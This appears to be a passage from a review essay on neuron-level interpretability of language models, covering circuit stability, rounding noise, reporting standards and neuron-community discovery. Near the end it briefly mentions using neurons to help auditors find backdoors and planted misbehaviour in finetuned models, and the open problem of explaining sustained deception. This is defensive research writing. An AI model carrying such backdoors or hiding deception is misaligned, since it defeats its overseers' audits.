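These sets were specific to their tasks, but in the median case only about 4 per cent of the neurons on an example's list belonged to the task's set. A set can therefore be important for a task overall while leaving out most of the neurons that rank highly on any one prompt.

**Held-out data** test whether the selection was due to chance, and researchers should use them for all the other controls too. Li and Subramani measured every ablation on 200 examples that were not used to choose the neurons. However, new examples in the same format are only a partial test. If every two-option question needs the same constant signal, the neurons that supply it will pass the test however many new two-option questions are used. The order of these controls is therefore only approximate, and passing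 a later one does not make up for failing an earlier one.

### How much circuits change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, three of the researchers who found 85 circuits in a tiny network, later examined stability in language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, and so as something that should come with a measure of uncertainty. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on subject–verb agreement, indirect object identification, and completing a date range with a later year.

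They first measured how much a connection's score varies from prompt to prompt, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. With exact patching in GPT-2 Small, this coefficient was often about 0.5, so a connection with an average effect of 0.20 would have a standard deviation of 0.10. With attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded 1, so the approximation added noise to variation that was already large.

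Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. With a coefficient of variation of 1, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. But a small difference in score can still add a connection to the circuit or remove it if the score is close to the cut-off.

To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the original prompts. They also tried newly generated datasets and reworded prompts. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits, measured by Jaccard similarity.

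| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
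| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |

The perfect scores in the last row are unimpressive because that circuit had only one connection with the standard settings. Oddly, bootstrap samples gave less stable circuits than new datasets did. In theory, two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size, so the new datasets may have been larger or more uniform. Méloux and colleagues suggest instead that the general mechanism stays the same when the prompts change, while individual connections vary.

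They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. It averaged 44 per cent for the bootstrap circuits and was 69 per cent for the indirect-object circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama. Many of these circuits were therefore poor explanations as well as unstable. A set that passed a strict faithfulness test might well be more stable.

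### How much they change with the settings

Choices in the method affected the result at least as much as the data did. Méloux and colleagues ran seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama and compared each circuit with the median one. For the later-year task, the least similar circuit had 10 connections, the median had 28, and they shared only 3. For indirect objects, the least similar pair had 9 and 6 connections and shared 1.

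In GPT-2 Small, however, the results were not arbitrary. Across 330 later-year circuits found with different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared at all, and seven connections appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, using 15,840 combinations of settings, with each setting taken from a published implementation. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections, partly because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a small circuit can't overlap much with a large one. But the circuits also differed in where they placed the behaviour, with about 48 per cent placing it mainly in early layers and 44 per cent in late ones. Two circuits of equal size implied different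 locations 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The searches therefore found real structure, but two researchers who chose different settings couldn't be confident of reaching the same conclusion.

Better scoring can reduce the instability. Ordinary integrated gradients average the slope over equal steps between two prompts, even if nearly all of an activation's change happens in one step. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* weights each slope by how much the activation changed in that step. With this weighting, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more, but different sentence patterns still produced different circuits.

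Another approach, used in *Certified Circuits* (2026), is to keep a component only if its estimated probability of selection is above a threshold, and otherwise abstain. In image models, circuits from different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.97. That stability comes partly from the selection rule, so it is weaker evidence that the components matter.

There is less evidence on individual neurons. *NeST* (2026) used a classifier to select neurons linked to safety and found an average overlap of 77 per cent across random seeds, with most of the changes among borderline neurons. Li and Subramani found an overlap of only 0.16 between the neuron sets that integrated gradients and RelP produced for the same task. Because models have so many neurons, overlap can be far above chance and still be low. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, the sets for different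 text generators had an average overlap of 0.073, about 24 times the chance level. If two lists of 200 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B had an overlap of 0.1, that would be more than 400 times the chance level, but the lists would share only 36 neurons.

### Rounding errors that look like effects

Models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. If a neuron lowers a logit of 20 by 0.04, the computed logit may stay at 20 or change by 0.125.

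Batch size, the number of prompts processed together, also affects the result. It can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because of rounding, a different order can give a different sum. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) compared runs of Qwen3-4B on 225 questions, processed one at a time and in batches of eight. The answer scores differed by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75. Repeating a run with the same batches gave identical numbers, so rerunning the same code does not reveal this variation.

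Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed only the batch size in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, this moved the residual stream by about 1 per cent and changed the first generated token for 2.1 per cent of prompts. In float32, which stores many more digits, no generated token changed. Float16 has the same number of bits as bfloat16, but the gaps between the numbers it can represent are one-eighth the size, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that the noise was also one-eighth as large.

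For single neurons, such noise can be larger than the effect. Yavuz found bfloat16 too coarse in the capitals experiment and repeated it in float32. The larger models in the two-step experiment had to stay in bfloat16, so Yavuz remeasured 30 subsets per question with a different batch size. The largest discrepancy in each model, which Yavuz calls the noise floor, ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits. Yavuz counted two neurons as interacting only if their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by at least three times this floor. In the noisiest model, Yavuz would not have counted interactions smaller than 1.5 logits.

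Computing both sides of a comparison in the same way removes some of the error. Yavuz included an unmodified prompt in every batch and measured each effect against it. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) found that 75 to 90 per cent of one apparent change in a model's activations was rounding error, but comparisons between conditions remained valid because the same error affected both and cancelled out.

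### What to report with a set of neurons

Other researchers can judge a set of neurons only if they know how its discoverers found and tested it. A useful report would include:

- the model, the prompts, the metric, the value that replaced each activation, and whether a neuron counts once or once per token position;
- the number of candidates, the rule for choosing how many to keep, and the size of the smallest subset that still works;
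- the model's original margin, and the effect on held-out prompts with a confidence interval;
- the results of many random draws from the same layers, and of values from other prompts;
- the effect on rephrasings and on unrelated tasks;
- how often each neuron reappears when the prompts or settings change;
- the number format, the batch size and the measured noise floor.

A confidence interval needs a precise definition of the effect it estimates. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines an effect as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. Under this definition, an interval for zero ablation on two-option questions applies only to that intervention and that kind of question, so it isn't a general measure of the neurons' importance.

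For stability, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 bootstrap samples and an average overlap above 0.8. *CIRCUS* (2026) records how often each component appears across many settings and sorts the components into core, contingent and noise. This is more informative for neurons, because a single average can't distinguish a set with a stable core from one that changes throughout. Low overlap doesn't necessarily disqualify a set, since interchangeable neurons may swap places from sample to sample. In that case, the sets from different samples should still have similar effects on the same held-out prompts.

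## How much of a model's behaviour comes down to few neurons

Researchers usually choose behaviours that are easy to measure when they trace behaviour to neurons. Subject–verb agreement, for example, has two clear answers, each one token long, and about 200 neurons account for the difference between them. Because researchers don't choose the behaviours at random, their successes don't show how much of a model's behaviour depends on few neurons.

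The claim that behaviour comes down to few neurons can also mean different things:

- A prediction is sparse if a small number of neurons is enough to produce it on one prompt.
- A group of neurons is reused if it does the same job on many prompts.
- A neuron is describable if a short description predicts when it will be active and what it will add.

A model can make sparse predictions, reuse the same neurons across prompts, or have neurons with clear meanings, without having the other two properties. If it needed only 100 neurons per prompt but a different 100 each time, every prediction would be sparse, but studying one prompt would not help explain the next. If 10,000 neurons contributed to a single fact and each had a clear meaning, we could describe what each neuron does, but the prediction would not be sparse.

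### Searching without a behaviour in mind

Shilov and colleagues tried to avoid choosing behaviours by hand. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly matter on the same prompts, and only then asked what each group does. This is how they found the group that helps choose a word after "an" and the one that copies names. Their method, neuron community discovery, works as follows:

1. Collect ten million prompts, each a piece of text that stops where the model has to predict the next token. The main sources were educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts.
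2. Score every neuron at the last token by activation times gradient, and keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
3. Count how many prompts put each pair of neurons on this list together, and connect the pair if the count is far above chance.
4. Split the resulting graph into groups whose members have strong connections to one another.
5. Test each group by ablation on new prompts.

Step 3 compares the count with chance because a neuron that is often on the list will appear there with many others, even unrelated ones. Suppose one neuron is on the list for 1 per cent of the ten million prompts and another for 0.5 per cent. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 500 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 22. The researchers required a count at least eight standard deviations above chance, which here means about 680 prompts. They also required at least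 five shared prompts, because even three would be far above chance for two neurons that are rarely on the list.

For step 4, they used a standard clustering method, the Leiden algorithm. Raising one of its settings requires stronger connections within a group, which makes the groups smaller. No single value worked for every mechanism, so they pooled the groups from six values. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which each appeared on the list for more than 20 per cent of prompts, and discarded groups of more than 128 neurons.

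A group then counts as explaining a prompt if, for some set of the layers it spans, it passes three tests at the last token:

- Zeroing the group's neurons in those layers changes the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Zeroing all the other neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, changes it by at most 0.2.
- Zeroing all the neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, changes it by at least 0.7.

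If the model was certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has roughly halved, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 0.82. The last test excludes layers that the model doesn't need on that prompt, because any group of neurons in them would look sufficient.

### One prompt in ten

Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on about 8.9 million new prompts. The table shows how many prompts at least one group explained.

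| Largest group allowed | Layers the group must explain | Prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

Some of these successes are luck, since there were thousands of groups and each could pass on any set of its layers. When the researchers shuffled neurons between groups in a smaller experiment, the shuffled groups still explained about 3 per cent of prompts under the one-layer criterion. Passing by chance in twelve layers at once is presumably much harder, so the 3.3 per cent in the third row may be further above chance than it looks.

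Even when a group's success is genuine, the group accounts only for what certain MLP layers contribute to the prediction at the last token, while attention and all the other layers run normally. The 10.3 per cent therefore does not measure how much of the model's computation small groups explain.

The behaviour may also depend on more neurons than the search finds. The scores and ablations cover only the last token, so on a prompt like "2+5=" the search would miss neurons that process the 2 or the 5 at its own position. Each run of the clustering assigns a neuron to a single group, although the neuron may take part in several mechanisms. The groups also change with the prompts used to build the graph. Sometimes two separate groups can each produce the prediction, and ablating only one may then have too little effect for that group to pass.

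When a group passes, the evidence for reuse can be very strong. The "an" group passed on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7 per cent of them ended in "an", even though nobody had set the search to look for articles.

### Mostly phrases, formatting and grammar

To see what the groups do, the researchers had a language model compare the predictions before and after each ablation for 5,281 groups, all from one clustering setting. The language model sorted these groups into eight classes.

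| Class | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a particular word | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

A typical phrase group has six neurons and promotes "each" only where "each other" is due. One suppression group has two neurons, both in layer 29. Without them, the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" rises from 0.21 to 0.74. Grammar groups are rare but explain many prompts, because choices such as "is" or "are" after "there" are very common.

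Retrieval and computation includes arithmetic, copying from the prompt and recalling facts. One group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 helps with multiplication. When the researchers ablated this group, the model factored 799 as 17 × 43 instead of 17 × 47. But the groups from this clustering setting explain only 5.7 per cent of all prompts, and retrieval and computation groups account for 2.9 per cent of those, or less than 0.2 per cent of the total.

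Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model has a few neurons dedicated to a function when the function is used often and its output must be exact, as with grammar or closing brackets. They haven't tested this, and their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily. The class labels may be wrong in places, but the broad pattern fits the text they used, because most next tokens in ordinary writing depend on wording and grammar and few depend on arithmetic.

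### The case for neurons as the basic units

The strongest claims for neurons come from researchers at Goodfire. In the October 2026 essay that includes the Lion King demonstration, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and that neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings mostly result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and comes to respond to related ones during training. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to an arbitrary mixture of patterns.

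Part of the argument rests on InceptionV1, an image model in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to interpret, a better architecture of the same size should not have fixed it. This is a good argument about InceptionV1, but language models may differ.

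The essay's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles (the positive and negative signs of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. Whether two jobs are related is also a matter of judgement, since people can find a link between almost any two things if they look for one. Cammarata reports watching a neuron acquire its offshoots in order, which is better evidence that they are related than a link found afterwards.

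In a companion paper published in November, Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping the 320 most active of these at each token and zeroing the other 92.2 per cent raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

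If the original loss was 2.0, a rise of 2.9 per cent is 0.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6 per cent. But the average loss would rise by the same amount if 49 out of every 50 tokens were unaffected and the fiftieth became 18 times less likely. A small rise in average loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the weak activations are unimportant for difficult tokens.

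The researchers then tested whether the neurons can be described in words. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy for many neurons, such as one that responds to Colorado, because random text seldom mentions their subject. The model could also simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was ablated, this simulation undid 73 per cent of the damage that any simulation could have undone. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This last result is particularly good evidence, because the descriptions had to work on text that the agents had not used to write them.

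Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron by its role in the surrounding circuits, meaning which earlier components activate it and how later ones use its output. They call each distinct role a mode. Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest, like a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Larger models need a smaller share but a larger number

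The 2.9 per cent result comes from one model. At the end of November, inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. This study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent, instead of fixing the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token. The table shows the dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
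|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, the share of neurons needed falls as the models grow. In Gemma 3, it drops from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold.

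An older study, *Neurons in Large Language Models* by Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, similarly found that larger models have a greater share of dead neurons, which never activate on the test data, and of neurons that respond only to particular tokens. This makes larger models sparser in relative terms, but it doesn't reduce the number of neurons someone would have to examine to account for a whole prediction.

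The counts may overstate how many neurons matter, because the test keeps the most active neurons, and activation was a poor guide to importance when Shilov and colleagues compared scoring methods. Ranking neurons by estimated effect might preserve the predictions with fewer. The comparison between model sizes also depends on the chosen limit, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so the limit allows them a smaller rise, such as 0.058 from a loss of 2.0 compared with 0.087 from a loss of 3.0. This stricter limit could explain part of the increase with model size.

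The result for the original Qwen model also looks less sparse when the shared expert is counted. Every token in that model passes through the shared expert as well as the experts the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included its neurons, the proportion of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. With all the neurons ranked together, 12 per cent had to be kept to stay within the same loss.

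A single distinction can depend on far fewer neurons than the model's full prediction. The 200 neurons in the agreement circuit carry only the distinction between a singular and a plural verb, whereas preserving the probability of every possible next token takes hundreds of thousands of neurons per token.

### Results that depend on the text

A neuron can look more or less selective depending on the tokens used to study it. The neurons in an expert appear unusually selective, but researchers measure them only on tokens that the router has already sorted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. This may not hold for the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is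 being routed.

The blogger testingthewaters (2026) objects more broadly, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, that results on ordinary documents are of limited use, because people want explanations of a model mainly to anticipate its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The blogger asks for tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on rare tokens that make models behave strangely, on system prompts and on jailbreaks, and suggests as a simple standard that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

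This is a reason to run further tests and doesn't show that neurons fail them, but an average over ordinary text could easily hide such failures. If one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, descriptions that fail on every jailbreak lower overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Shilov and colleagues' search has a similar weakness, because it can't form a group for a behaviour that hardly ever occurs in its data.

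Two other papers compare neurons with alternative units. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* requires a basic unit to account accurately for the model's internal activity and to keep a clear meaning when the text changes. Neither neurons nor learned features fully met both requirements, and the paper proposes new units for Gemma and Llama models that come closer to meeting them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. If Cammarata is right that older architectures made neurons messy, neurons would probably do badly in AlexNet anyway, so this result is weak evidence about recent models.

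### Facts spread over many related neurons

Recalling a fact is a useful test because the answer is short but the knowledge behind it is broad. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the information that the previous one was "Michael". The combination works like a database key: MLP layers respond to it by adding what the model knows about Michael Jordan, including much more than his sport, to the residual stream. A search restricted to the last token, such as community discovery, would miss this lookup.

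Shone and Dunlap usually had to switch off many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons stood for related concepts. As an invented example, suppose that "basketball" leads the next-best sport by 6 logits, and that 60 neurons for ideas such as athletes, Chicago and ball games each add 0.15 to that lead. If the effects are additive, a researcher has to remove more than 40 of them to change the answer. No single neuron stores the fact, but someone who read all 60 descriptions could easily guess the subject.

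This seems to conflict with Yavuz's experiments, in which altering between one and eight neurons could change the answer to a two-step question. But those models were small, and the original answer often had only a narrow lead. Yavuz also copied in activations from a question with a different answer, which both weakens the original answer and pushes the model towards the new one. Switching neurons off weakens the original answer without deliberately promoting another.

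Spreading recall of a fact across many neurons makes the fact hard to delete, but it is less of a problem for someone who wants to know what information the model is using, provided that the neuron descriptions are accurate and there is time to read them all. A person can easily read 60 descriptions, but reading 286,000 for every token would require automated tools, and people would then have to trust the tools' summaries.

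### Behaviours that unfold over many tokens

The best-supported neuron circuits explain agreement, sums or two-step facts, where a single token shows the answer. None of them explains how a model plans a long argument or keeps up a deception through a conversation. For these, the model writes hundreds of tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. A full explanation would have to follow information through attention and the model's own earlier text, as well as through MLP neurons.

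Shone and Dunlap's work on finetuned models partly addresses complex behaviour, because it used neurons to help an auditor find backdoors and other planted misbehaviour. But the researchers could compare each model with its version before finetuning. This comparison can identify the neurons that changed without explaining how they produce a whole response, and it isn't available for behaviour that the model acquired gradually during pre-training.

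Some of the difficulty may lie in the idea of a circuit. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field lacks a clear account of what computation in a neural network consists of, and that seemingly minor questions, such as where one circuit ends and another begins, are the central problem. Choosing neurons as the units doesn't answer those questions. The 60 neurons in the basketball example could be one mechanism for recalling the fact, or several that happen to support the same word, and descriptions of the individual neurons wouldn't show which.
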